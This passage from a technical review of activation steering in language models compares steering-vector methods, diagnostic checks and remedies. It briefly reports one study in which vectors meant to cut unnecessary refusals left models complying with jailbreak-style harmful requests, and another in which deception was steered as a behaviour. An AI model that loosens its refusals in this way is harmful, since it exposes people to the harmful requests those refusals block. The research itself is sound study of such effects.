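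Hu and colleagues replaced the single axis with four: equality versus markets, internationalism versus the nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They wrote separate statements for each and computed separate vectors. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the principal-component vectors for economic equality and civil authority still had a correlation of 0.85, even though one is left-leaning and the other right-leaning. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. (The text names these two views, but the labels on the accompanying plot don't include equality, so it isn't entirely clear which vectors the figures describe.)

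Both correlations come from vectors built with Hu and colleagues' four-way scheme, so the change from 0.85 to −0.17 is an effect of moving to a later layer. They instead credit the scheme with separating the concepts. Their classifier results are better evidence for the labels. A classifier trained on a single left–right axis did reasonably well on new statements like the training ones but worse on questions from outside political quizzes, while classifiers trained on the separate axes stayed accurate on those questions.

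The study shows that two concepts that overlap at one layer may be distinct at another, and that more precise labels can help separate them. Adding the vectors shifted the models' answers towards the chosen political leaning. But a low correlation between directions doesn't guarantee that steering changes economic views without changing civil ones. The four political axes are an easier test than warmth and empathy because they are much further apart in meaning.

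### When the vector misses a concept's place in a hierarchy

Mathematics allows a stricter test because its concepts have exact definitions. For example, every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field, so "ring" is a parent of "field". Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for such concepts in two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. These are also average-difference vectors, each computed as the average activation at the last token of texts about a concept, minus the average over all concepts.

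For 12 pairs of parent and child concepts, Gangloff added the parent's vector while the model continued a text about the child. The model then reread its own output without steering, and Gangloff measured how far the activations had shifted along the vectors of 136 concepts. If steering were precise, the largest shift would have been along the parent's vector. That shift was larger on average than the shifts along the vectors of the parent's close relatives, but its median rank was only 17th to 48th.

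The parent's low rank doesn't prove that steering failed, because the measurement itself is imprecise. When Gangloff inserted real sentences about the parent into unsteered texts, the parent ranked even lower, between 44th and 86th.

A separate check gives clearer evidence of failure. Gangloff used questions unrelated to the concepts, such as how many seconds are in a week, and had another language model judge which of two answers was more about a given concept. When one answer contained a single extra sentence about the concept, without naming it, the judge's net preference for that answer was 0.33, on a scale where 1 means always. Steering shifted the activations in the expected direction, and further than the extra sentence did, but it changed the content of the text very little, and the judge's preference was at most 0.01.

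Steering had some effect where the concept was already relevant. On texts about the child, adding the parent's vector in the 7-billion-parameter model raised mentions of the parent's name from 0.51 to about 0.7 per 100 words. In that model, even the activations shifted reliably only when the added vector was roughly 0.36 to 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. Above that range, the text became incoherent.

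Gangloff suggests that this happens because reading a concept differs from writing about it. For each concept, he estimated the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name, and compared it with the concept vector. For 48 emotions, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts it was typically 0.01 to 0.02, so their vectors would need to be 50 to 100 times as strong as the name's own direction to raise the name's probability as much.

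| Type of concept | Rank of the name, 7 billion | Rank of the name, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concepts named by common words | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

The ranks in the table come from sorting every token in the vocabulary by how much the concept vector raised its probability. Emotion vectors strongly promoted the emotion's name, while most mathematical vectors hardly promoted theirs. Across 48 mathematical concepts, the similarity between the two directions predicted the rank well, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.85. The test covers only names, and only the first token of longer names, so it may miss other ways of expressing a concept. Still, the results suggest why a vector can detect a concept accurately but have little effect on the text.

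The vectors also failed to capture the hierarchy of concepts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, texts about a child concept scored 76% as high on the parent concept's vector as the parent's own texts did, and texts about unrelated concepts scored close to zero. So the vectors reflected which concepts are close together. But once Gangloff compared only pairs that were equally far apart, the vectors were no better than chance at telling a concept's ancestors from unrelated concepts, and they didn't show which of two related concepts included the other. Simple word counts from the same texts gave the same results.

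The models do have information about these fine distinctions. Gangloff trained a classifier on statements such as "ℤ is a group" and tested it on near misses, in which an object belongs to the parent concept but not to the child. The classifier scored about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one at separating near misses from true statements; guessing would score 0.5.

An average difference can also capture some fine distinctions. Gangloff computed a second set of vectors from questions such as whether a given object is an abelian group, using the activation at the token that names the object. On questions about other objects, these vectors separated members from non-members with scores of 0.82–0.89, while the ordinary concept vectors scored 0.44–0.52. Both kinds of vector are single directions computed as average differences, so the ordinary vectors failed because of the choice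 of texts, tokens and comparison group. Gangloff tested the second set only for reading activations, so it may not improve steering.

### When the target needs knowledge or exact form

Some targets are hard to steer towards even though no close neighbour interferes. Bas and Novak computed average-difference vectors for 50 behaviours, each from 200 examples, and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the results with those from prompting the same model. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

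| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't add facts. The high score for prompting shows that the model already had the knowledge to imitate Curie, but the vector didn't make the model use it. One possible reason is that a prompt contains Curie's name. Gangloff cites earlier research in which models retrieved facts about a subject at the tokens that name it. A vector added to an ordinary question provides no such token, so the model may adopt a scientist's tone without retrieving any facts about Curie's life.

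The personality scores measure only how strongly an answer shows a trait, so a model can score high for extraversion by talking in an extremely extraverted way while ignoring the question. Bas and Novak graded relevance and coherence separately, and steered answers did much worse than prompted ones on both. Across all the behaviours, relevance averaged 44.0 for steering and about 80 for prompting, while coherence averaged 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

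They also tried a range of strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviour peaked at a low or moderate strength, then weakened as the text broke down. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Public figures did worst in this experiment too, but character types and style cues had the highest peaks, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The poor result for public figures is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the other types.

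*When is Your LLM Steerable?* has more detailed evidence on form. It divides 150 concepts into three groups of 50: surface features, such as emojis, capital letters and bold text; what an answer does, such as asking a clarifying question or giving a warning; and personas, topics and overall framing. A steered answer counted as a success only if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The table gives the success rates (%) for average-difference vectors.

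| Model | Surface features | What the answer does | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

In every model, steering succeeded less than half as often for surface features as for the other groups. Vectors from classifiers gave the same ranking. The percentages are all low, partly because they appear to average over every steering strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong.

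The two studies partly disagree about style, since Bas and Novak found high peaks for style cues. Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured steering. Bas and Novak looked at the best strength and scored the behaviour separately from coherence, while *When is Your LLM Steerable?* required both at once and included every strength. In its example of steering that is too strong, the answer to a question about machine learning becomes a string of emojis, which would score highly on style alone but fails under the stricter rule. A surface feature that works only in a narrow range of strengths could therefore have a high peak in Bas and Novak's study and a low average in the other.

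Bas and Novak's results also varied widely between style features. Steering produced double spacing well, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting. A likely reason is that steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas a formatting rule depends on position. An emoji belongs at the end of a sentence, not after every word, and writing in capitals requires a different token for almost every word. Both studies are consistent with steering being unreliable for exact formatting, but they don't settle whether style as a whole is harder to steer than personality.

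A fixed vector can sometimes control exact form. In tests by Xu, Xu and colleagues, a vector trained by optimisation did fairly well at exact wording. The same may be true for knowledge, but Bas and Novak didn't test trained vectors.

### Which senses of "fine" the evidence supports

The evidence is weakest for the idea that steering fails on concepts low in a hierarchy of meaning. Nava and Wyart's theorem gives reason to expect problems when the vector is the first principal component of a pool of varied words, but not when it is the average difference across well-matched pairs. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering a model to ask a clarifying question or give a warning was slightly easier than steering it to adopt a whole persona. Gangloff's vectors did not capture the relation between parent and child concepts, but using other texts and tokens recovered part of it.

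Broad distinctions can also be hard to capture. In *From Stories to Features*, truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% of pairs to give a stable vector in all three models. The stories on the two sides of these pairs used similar words, and across the collection, pairs with more similar wording tended to take longer. A lie can be worded exactly like a true statement, so the difference is more in the situation than the vocabulary. Another difficulty unrelated to breadth, indicated by Robertson and colleagues' granularity score, is that some concepts' directions change from one question to the next.

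There is a much better case that steering loses fine distinctions between closely related concepts. Average-difference vectors for warmth and empathy are almost the same, and in the experiments on semantic scales, spillover grew with this kind of similarity. An empathy vector may therefore make a text warmer as well as more empathetic. *From Stories to Features* didn't measure whether steering towards empathy also increased warmth, so the size of the spillover for this pair is only predicted from the similarity of the vectors.

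Steering is also harder when the activations represent a concept only faintly, as the strong correlation between readability and steering in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* suggested. But Gangloff's results show that a clear representation isn't enough. Both of his models distinguished members of a concept from near misses far better than chance, and the larger one did so almost perfectly, yet the ordinary concept vectors barely affected the text. Steering depends on how much the vector overlaps with the directions that change the output.

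Steering fails badly in several models when the target requires particular knowledge or wording, such as imitating Marie Curie or following a strict format. Vectors computed from average differences fail as much as those computed from principal components, so switching between the two methods would help little.

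## Testing a vector and choosing a remedy

When steering fails, the cause may be the examples, the calculation, the steering strength, or the use of one fixed direction. Seven checks help distinguish these causes. Four need only the recorded activations, and the other three need steered text.

### Checks on the activations

The first check is the explained variance of the first principal component. If it is barely higher than that of the next few components, the difference vectors have no dominant direction, and the first component may mostly reflect chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison with random vectors gives a baseline. A high explained variance does not show that the component represents the concept. In the earlier examples with four difference vectors, the uncentred first component represents the concept when the concept is strong and text length when it is weak, but its share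 of the squared length is similar in both cases (71% and 67%).

Running the same analysis on differences between pairs of positive texts tests whether a component is a nuisance. Both texts in each pair express the concept, so a leading component that reappears probably comes from topic, length or style.

The next check is the cosine similarity between the first component and the average difference, ignoring the sign. If it is close to 1, the two vectors are nearly interchangeable. If it is close to 0, the component doesn't capture what the pairs share. The first cause to rule out is that the software centred differences that all run the same way. If the cosine is still low without centring, nuisance variation probably outweighs the concept, and the average difference is the safer choice. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the component is still more than 70 degrees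 from the average difference. A high cosine doesn't prove that either vector is good, because a flaw in the examples can affect both.

The next step is to measure how well the difference vectors agree, by averaging each one's cosine similarity to their mean. The table shows the results of these three checks for the two examples.

| Check | Strong concept | Weak concept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length along the first component | 71% | 67% |
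| Cosine between the first component and the average difference | 1 | 0 |
| Average cosine between each difference and the average difference | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Agreement has the best experimental support of the three. Joschka Braun tested it in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis written in 2025 and posted in 2026. For each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun computed a steering vector by averaging the difference vectors from 250 pairs. Braun then used 500 other two-option questions per behaviour to measure how far steering moved the model's preference towards the target answer, and how often it moved the preference the wrong way. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger average effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction. Among the six behaviours that steered worst, some difference vectors were perpendicular to the average.

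Braun also compared seven kinds of source prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a final answer. For a given behaviour, the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Behaviours that could be steered well using one kind of prompt also tended to be steered well using the others, so reliability in these tests depended more on the behaviour than on the prompt format. The thesis tested only one model, using only two-option questions and vectors computed from average differences, so its results may not carry over to free writing or to vectors from principal components.

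Even pure noise gives an agreement score of about 1/√n for n pairs, because each difference vector is part of the average it is compared with. That is 0.09 for 128 pairs but 0.45 for five, so a score of 0.4 from five pairs is no better than chance.

The last check on activations is to project the positive and negative groups onto the vector and measure their separation with Cohen's d, as Srivastav did when choosing a component. Braun found that a higher d also predicted larger effects and fewer effects in the wrong direction. For behaviours that steered well, the two groups hardly overlapped.

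Separation should be measured on pairs that were not used to compute the vector. Suppose 128 difference vectors in 4,096 dimensions contain only noise, equal in every direction. Along their own average, they will lie about 5.7 standard deviations above zero, which looks like perfect separation, whereas new pairs would be centred on zero. If separation is high on the original pairs but disappears on new ones, the vector has captured noise. If it is low on both, the concept may be only weakly represented at that layer, or the examples may be too poorly matched to isolate it.

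A vector that separates examples well may still steer poorly, as the classifier vectors in *AXBENCH* did, so these checks are better for ruling out bad vectors than for confirming good ones.

### Checks on the steered text

After a vector passes the checks on activations, the next step is to test it on the model's output. This means searching over layers and strengths, then comparing the vector with random ones of the same length. If a random vector changes the target property as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model, not from the concept. A random vector mostly misses the few directions along which activations vary most, so it is a fairly weak baseline. A stronger baseline is a vector computed from the same pairs after swapping the positive and negative labels in a random half of them. That vector still reflects the texts' topics and styles but little of the concept.

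It also helps to compare the vector with a prompt that asks for the property. If both fail, the model may be unable to produce the property. If only the prompt succeeds, the model has the ability but the vector doesn't bring it out, as with Bas and Novak's imitations of Marie Curie. The share of inputs that steering makes worse is worth reporting along with the average effect, because an average gain of 10 points could mean that every input improved slightly, or that many improved a lot while others got worse.

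The next check is whether steering changes anything besides the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Navita Goyal and Hal Daumé divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves properties closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves those related properties on unusual or adversarial inputs. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

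Their own case study tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, without making them comply with harmful ones. The researchers tested five methods, none of them based on principal components, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering usually reduced unnecessary refusals, and the models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused ordinary harmful requests. But they became less safe when the harmful requests included text designed to get past safety training, even though the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve proper refusals. A spillover test that uses only familiar inputs can therefore miss harmful side effects.

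For an empathy vector, the equivalent test would score the steered text for warmth, care and emotional availability, as well as for empathy. It should include different kinds of request, such as a complaint to a shop and a message to a grieving friend. Some rise in warmth is reasonable, because empathetic people are often warm. Prompting the model for empathy alone, without steering, gives a baseline for how much of the rise comes from the meaning of the word. A much larger rise under steering would point to a fault in the vector.

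The final check is of fluency, at the strength that will be used in practice. In Goyal and Daumé's tests on Qwen-7B, a vector trained by optimisation raised compliance with harmless requests by only four percentage points, while accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 62% to 33% and the fluency score collapsed. If they had measured only compliance, the vector would have looked like a small success.

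A steered model that is fluent in a single answer may not stay fluent over a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and compared the first three replies with the last three. With average-difference vectors, the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% as the model got stuck repeating itself. Prompting kept every reply fluent, but the share that expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71%.

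### Why a vector works on some inputs and fails on others

A vector can pass these checks on average and still fail on particular inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these failures come from the geometry of the activations, not just from a poorly estimated vector. They still treat each concept as a direction but drop the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. The directions can't all be perpendicular if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

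The account starts with the activation for one input and a second activation that would lead to fluent text expressing the target concept. The direction from the first to the second is the axis of the cylinder. Many concepts contribute to the difference between the two activations, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. These contributions add up to a vector along the axis, so their perpendicular parts must cancel.

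To make the perpendicular parts easier to study, Gao and colleagues reduce them to a plane. One direction of the plane comes from the target concept, and the other is the first principal component of the remaining concepts' perpendicular directions. A steering vector computed from many examples seldom aligns exactly with an individual input's axis, so part of it falls in this plane. The target concept appears at a lower steering strength if that part favours it, but only at a higher strength or not at all if that part favours the competing concepts. The regions of the plane where steering works easily are called sensitive sectors.

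Gao and colleagues prove that the difference vector isn't enough to locate these sectors. Suppose a flat sheet has three concept directions: right, up and diagonal. A difference of one step right and one step up could be one unit each of the "right" and "up" concepts, or 1.4 units of "diagonal" alone. The same steering vector could help in one case and hinder in the other, even though the difference vector is the same in both.

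They tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of an average-difference vector that was perpendicular to each input's axis. The concept then needed a higher strength to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. In another, they compared pairs of inputs for the same concept. If similar difference vectors led to similar results, those inputs should have needed similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

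Both results fit the hypothesis, but the second supports it only weakly, because very noisy measurements of when a concept first appears would also produce a correlation near zero. A third test fits a formula in which the effect of steering is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the vector and the axis and both exponents are positive. This formula gives no effect for a vector exactly along the axis, the direction Gao and colleagues describe as ideal, so it can only be an approximation for vectors somewhat off the axis.

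Gao and colleagues criticise attempts to predict steering from separation, but their results are compatible with Braun's. Agreement and separation can indicate which behaviours will steer well on average without indicating which individual inputs will respond. A more precise average may therefore not help with the inputs that fail. Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors, which the model computes separately for each input, are a more natural remedy because they approximate each input's own axis.

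### Removing nuisance variation

If the checks point to topic, style or length, the simplest remedy is to balance the examples. Where that isn't possible, contrastive covariance steering, which Xenos and colleagues proposed in October 2026, can remove some nuisance variation without labels for that variation. But it needs labelled texts for several other concepts, which show how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the target.

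The method has five steps:

1. Average the activations for each concept's texts, then average those averages to get the grand mean μ_G. The target's shift is δ = μ_t − μ_G, where μ_t is the target's own average.
2. For each concept c, subtract the grand mean from its activations and compute their scatter matrix S_c. This is like a covariance matrix, except that it also includes the concept's own shift from the grand mean.
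3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter: A = S_t − r × average(S_c). The number r sets how heavily to penalise directions along which the other concepts vary.
4. Find the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions along which the target's activations extend furthest after the penalty.
5. Project the target's shift onto those k directions. The steering vector is v = Pδ, where P is the projection.

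With r = 0, step 4 would be an ordinary principal component analysis of the target's activations, measured from the grand mean. The penalty separates a direction that matters for the target from one along which everything varies.

Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents topic, and an imbalance in the examples gives a shift of (2, 3), which points 56 degrees away from the concept. Let the target's activations have a variance of 1 in each direction around their own average, and let the other concepts' average scatter be 1 along the concept and 16 along topic. With r = 1 and k = 1, the matrix A has 4 and −6 on its diagonal and 6 off the diagonal. Its leading eigenvector is 25 degrees from the concept, and raising r to 3 reduces the angle to 8 degrees. The penalty corrects most of the imbalance, but the result depends on choosing r well.

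Xenos and colleagues tested the idea by introducing a topic imbalance into the data for ten *AXBENCH* concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mixture and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The table gives steering scores from 0 to 2. The last method uses the true topic labels to remove the topic direction, so its scores show how well steering could work with perfect knowledge of the nuisance.

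| Method | Balanced examples | Planted topic | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from the grand mean, without projection | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Topic direction removed using labels | – | 0.583 | – |

Without projection, the vector ended up close to the topic direction and lost 46% of its score, whereas with projection it was almost perpendicular to that direction and lost only 12%. This is strong evidence that the method removes the kind of nuisance it was designed for, though the test covered only ten concepts. A feature found only in the target's texts would be harder to remove. For example, if every text about the target were unusually long and the other concepts' texts varied little in length, the method could leave length in the vector.

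The next table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on a larger set of *AXBENCH* concepts, using the same scale.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 |
| "RepE" | 0.44 |
| Average difference | 0.48 |
| "PCA" | 0.53 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, same k and r for every concept | 0.70 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, k and r tuned for each concept | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 1.03 |

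The fixed settings give the fairer comparison with the average difference, which has no similar parameters to tune. The method still scores clearly higher at these settings. Both parts of the method contribute. Projection alone raised the scores of ordinary average differences by 0.28 to 0.36 across three models, and the scores of shifts from the grand mean by 0.17 to 0.19.

The two baselines based on principal components differ from the method in *Representation Engineering*, where Zou and colleagues compute differences between pairs of activations. The "RepE" baseline instead subtracts the average negative activation from every positive one and takes the leading direction of the results. This keeps the shift towards the concept but can't cancel what two matched texts have in common, so more of their topic and style remains. The "PCA" baseline uses leading components of the target's activations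 after subtracting their own average, so its score is weak evidence about the first component of well-matched differences.

Prompting still beats contrastive covariance steering on *AXBENCH* in all three models, but steering does better in every model on truthfulness, personality and emotion. In Gemma, for example, steering scores 89.4 out of 100 on emotion and prompting scores 76.7. A better prompt might narrow the gap, because the prompts were short, general instructions, and the truthfulness prompt lowered Gemma's score from 79.5 to 71.9. In the long conversations, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%, and the method finished ahead of prompting.

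To help separate empathy from warmth, warmth could be included among the other concepts, which would penalise what the two share. But the penalty uses the average scatter of all the other concepts, so warmth would have little influence in a pool of 50. In tests with different pool sizes, 5–10 other concepts gave most of the benefit, and scores peaked at 20 and fell at 50. A small pool of the target's nearest neighbours would be worth testing, though it might remove so much of the vector that little remained to steer with.

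When a vector overlaps with a single neighbour, a more direct remedy is to subtract the neighbour's direction. One method that Goyal and Daumé tested subtracts the direction for proper refusal from the vector for unnecessary refusal, then projects the result out of the activations. In all four models, it preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests at least as well as the average difference did. But like the other methods, it failed on adversarial requests. The empathy vector in *From Stories to Features* is so close to the one for warmth that the subtraction would leave only a third of its length. Scaling the vector back up to its original length would then triple any noise in what remained.

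### Using different vectors in different contexts

If the difference vectors form several groups that point in different directions, an average may suit none of them. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single vector with a mixture of local ones. Its method, CHaRS, starts with two sets of activations, such as those for toxic and neutral text, and doesn't require matched pairs.

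CHaRS first divides each set into K clusters and finds the centre of each. It then matches the clusters by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. The matching is soft, so a toxic cluster can be linked to several neutral ones with different weights. Each link gives a local vector from the toxic centre to the neutral centre. When the model processes a new text, CHaRS averages the local vectors, giving more weight to those that start near the current activation, and adds the result to that activation.

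Suppose two toxic clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the matching neutral clusters have centres at (0, 2) and (12, 0). The local vectors from toxic to neutral are then (0, 2) and (2, 0). If the clusters are the same size, a single fixed vector would be the average, (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from both. CHaRS would use mostly (0, 2) near the first toxic cluster, mostly (2, 0) near the second, and (1, 1) halfway between. With only one cluster per class (K = 1), CHaRS reduces to the ordinary difference between the class averages.

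In one variant, Abdullaev and colleagues use principal components to simplify the mixture. They subtract the average local vector and keep only the directions in which the local vectors vary most. Subtracting the average does no harm here because they add it back afterwards. The components describe how the steering direction changes between contexts, and the average supplies the shift that all contexts share.

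The table shows the percentage of outputs that a language model judged to be toxic, across 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | CHaRS with leading components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The improvement is clearest in Llama. In Gemma, the one-point gain over Linear-AcT is smaller than the reported variation in the CHaRS score. Linear-AcT learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of the activations, rather than adding a single fixed vector. The results therefore show that CHaRS can beat a stronger method, but not how much it gains from using several local vectors instead of one. Side effects were small. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.5% without steering to 64.5% with CHaRS, and the model became slightly worse at predicting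 Wikipedia text.

Clustering leaves fewer examples for each local vector. Under the earlier noise model, with a ratio of 20, splitting 128 pairs evenly into eight groups would reduce the cosine between the average difference and the true direction from 0.62 to 0.27. Mixing the local vectors recovers some of this loss, but clustering makes sense only when there is plenty of data and the direction changes between contexts. If the direction changes with almost every question, contrast vectors are a better fit.

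### Noisy vectors and vectors that bundle several concepts

The first remedy for a noisy vector is more contrast pairs. If more aren't available, a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into candidate features, can help. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses an autoencoder already trained on ordinary text. The method keeps only the features that best separate positive from negative examples, rebuilds the activations from them, and computes the concept vector again. The autoencoder learned from far more text than the contrast examples contain, so its features can filter out chance patterns in a small dataset.

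In tests on several high-level concepts, the method significantly raised the success rate of steering with average-difference and classifier vectors. The study didn't test principal components. Filtering the same way before a principal component analysis should also help, because it leaves fewer directions in which noise can accumulate. It won't fix unbalanced examples. If all the positive texts are about sport, a sport feature will separate the two groups well and pass the filter. The method also requires a good autoencoder trained for the right model and layer. Goyal and Daumé cite evidence that autoencoders depend heavily on their training data and often lack clear features for important concepts such as refusal.

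A stable vector can still combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) splits such vectors into parts. In one experiment, the positive texts were answers to biomedical questions and the negative texts were answers to general instructions. Steering with the average difference made the models write about scattered topics, including immune signalling, mouse experiments and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

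To separate these, they paired each token's activation from the biomedical answers with the most similar activation from the general ones and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a small autoencoder on the differences. It had 16 features and used about four to rebuild each difference. They did not centre the data, so that each rebuilt difference was a sum of feature directions. They then steered a model with each direction, had a language model describe the effect, and kept the directions whose effects were distinct and relevant. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the biomedical vector yielded four directions: cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications.

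To test consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the models on 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each answer. They measured how similar these names were in meaning. They also replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition of the uncentred differences, which gives the same directions as an uncentred principal component analysis. The table shows the average similarity for the biomedical data. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same concept appeared every time.

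| Model and layer | Average difference | Autoencoder directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Llama3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Llama3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |

Both methods gave more consistent directions than the average difference, and principal components did better than the autoencoder in three of the four cases. On a second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe answers, each method did better in two cases. Part of the advantage over the average difference comes from the selection step, which discards directions with unclear effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same selection to randomly chosen difference vectors, it accounted for some of the improvement but usually not all.

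The methods diverged when the researchers allowed more than 16 directions. The autoencoder found more and finer concepts, while principal component analysis produced only a few more usable directions, which were no finer. A likely reason is that principal components must be perpendicular to one another. Two concepts with nearly the same direction, like warmth and empathy, can't both be principal components of the same data, but an autoencoder can give each its own direction. Better examples or a different steering strength wouldn't remove this limit as long as both concepts had to come from one principal component analysis.

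The autoencoder also has limits. Hiramatsu and colleagues note that their directions don't cover every concept in the data and can change with the training sample. The method also needs thousands of examples, and language models do nearly all the interpreting and scoring, with no human labels to check the results against. Nobody has yet used it to separate warmth from empathy.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

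Several faults can occur together, so it makes sense to try the cheapest remedy first and repeat the checks after each change.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First component nearly perpendicular to the average difference | Centring, or nuisance variation larger than the concept | Keep the average shift in the analysis, or use the average difference |
| Good separation on the original pairs but not on new ones | Too few examples | More pairs, or denoising with a sparse autoencoder |
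| Steering also changes topic, style or length | Unbalanced examples | Rebalance them, or use contrastive covariance steering |
| Good separation on new pairs but little effect on the text | Poor layer or strength, or a direction the model doesn't use for output | Search over settings, record different tokens, or train a vector by optimisation |
| Steering works on some inputs and fails on others | A direction that changes with context | CHaRS, or a contrast vector for each input |
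| Steering brings in several unrelated themes | A bundle of concepts | Split the vector with a small autoencoder |
| A neighbouring concept rises with the target | Nearly the same direction | Contrast the two concepts directly, or subtract the neighbour's direction |
| A prompt succeeds where every fixed vector fails | A target that needs knowledge or exact wording | Use the prompt |
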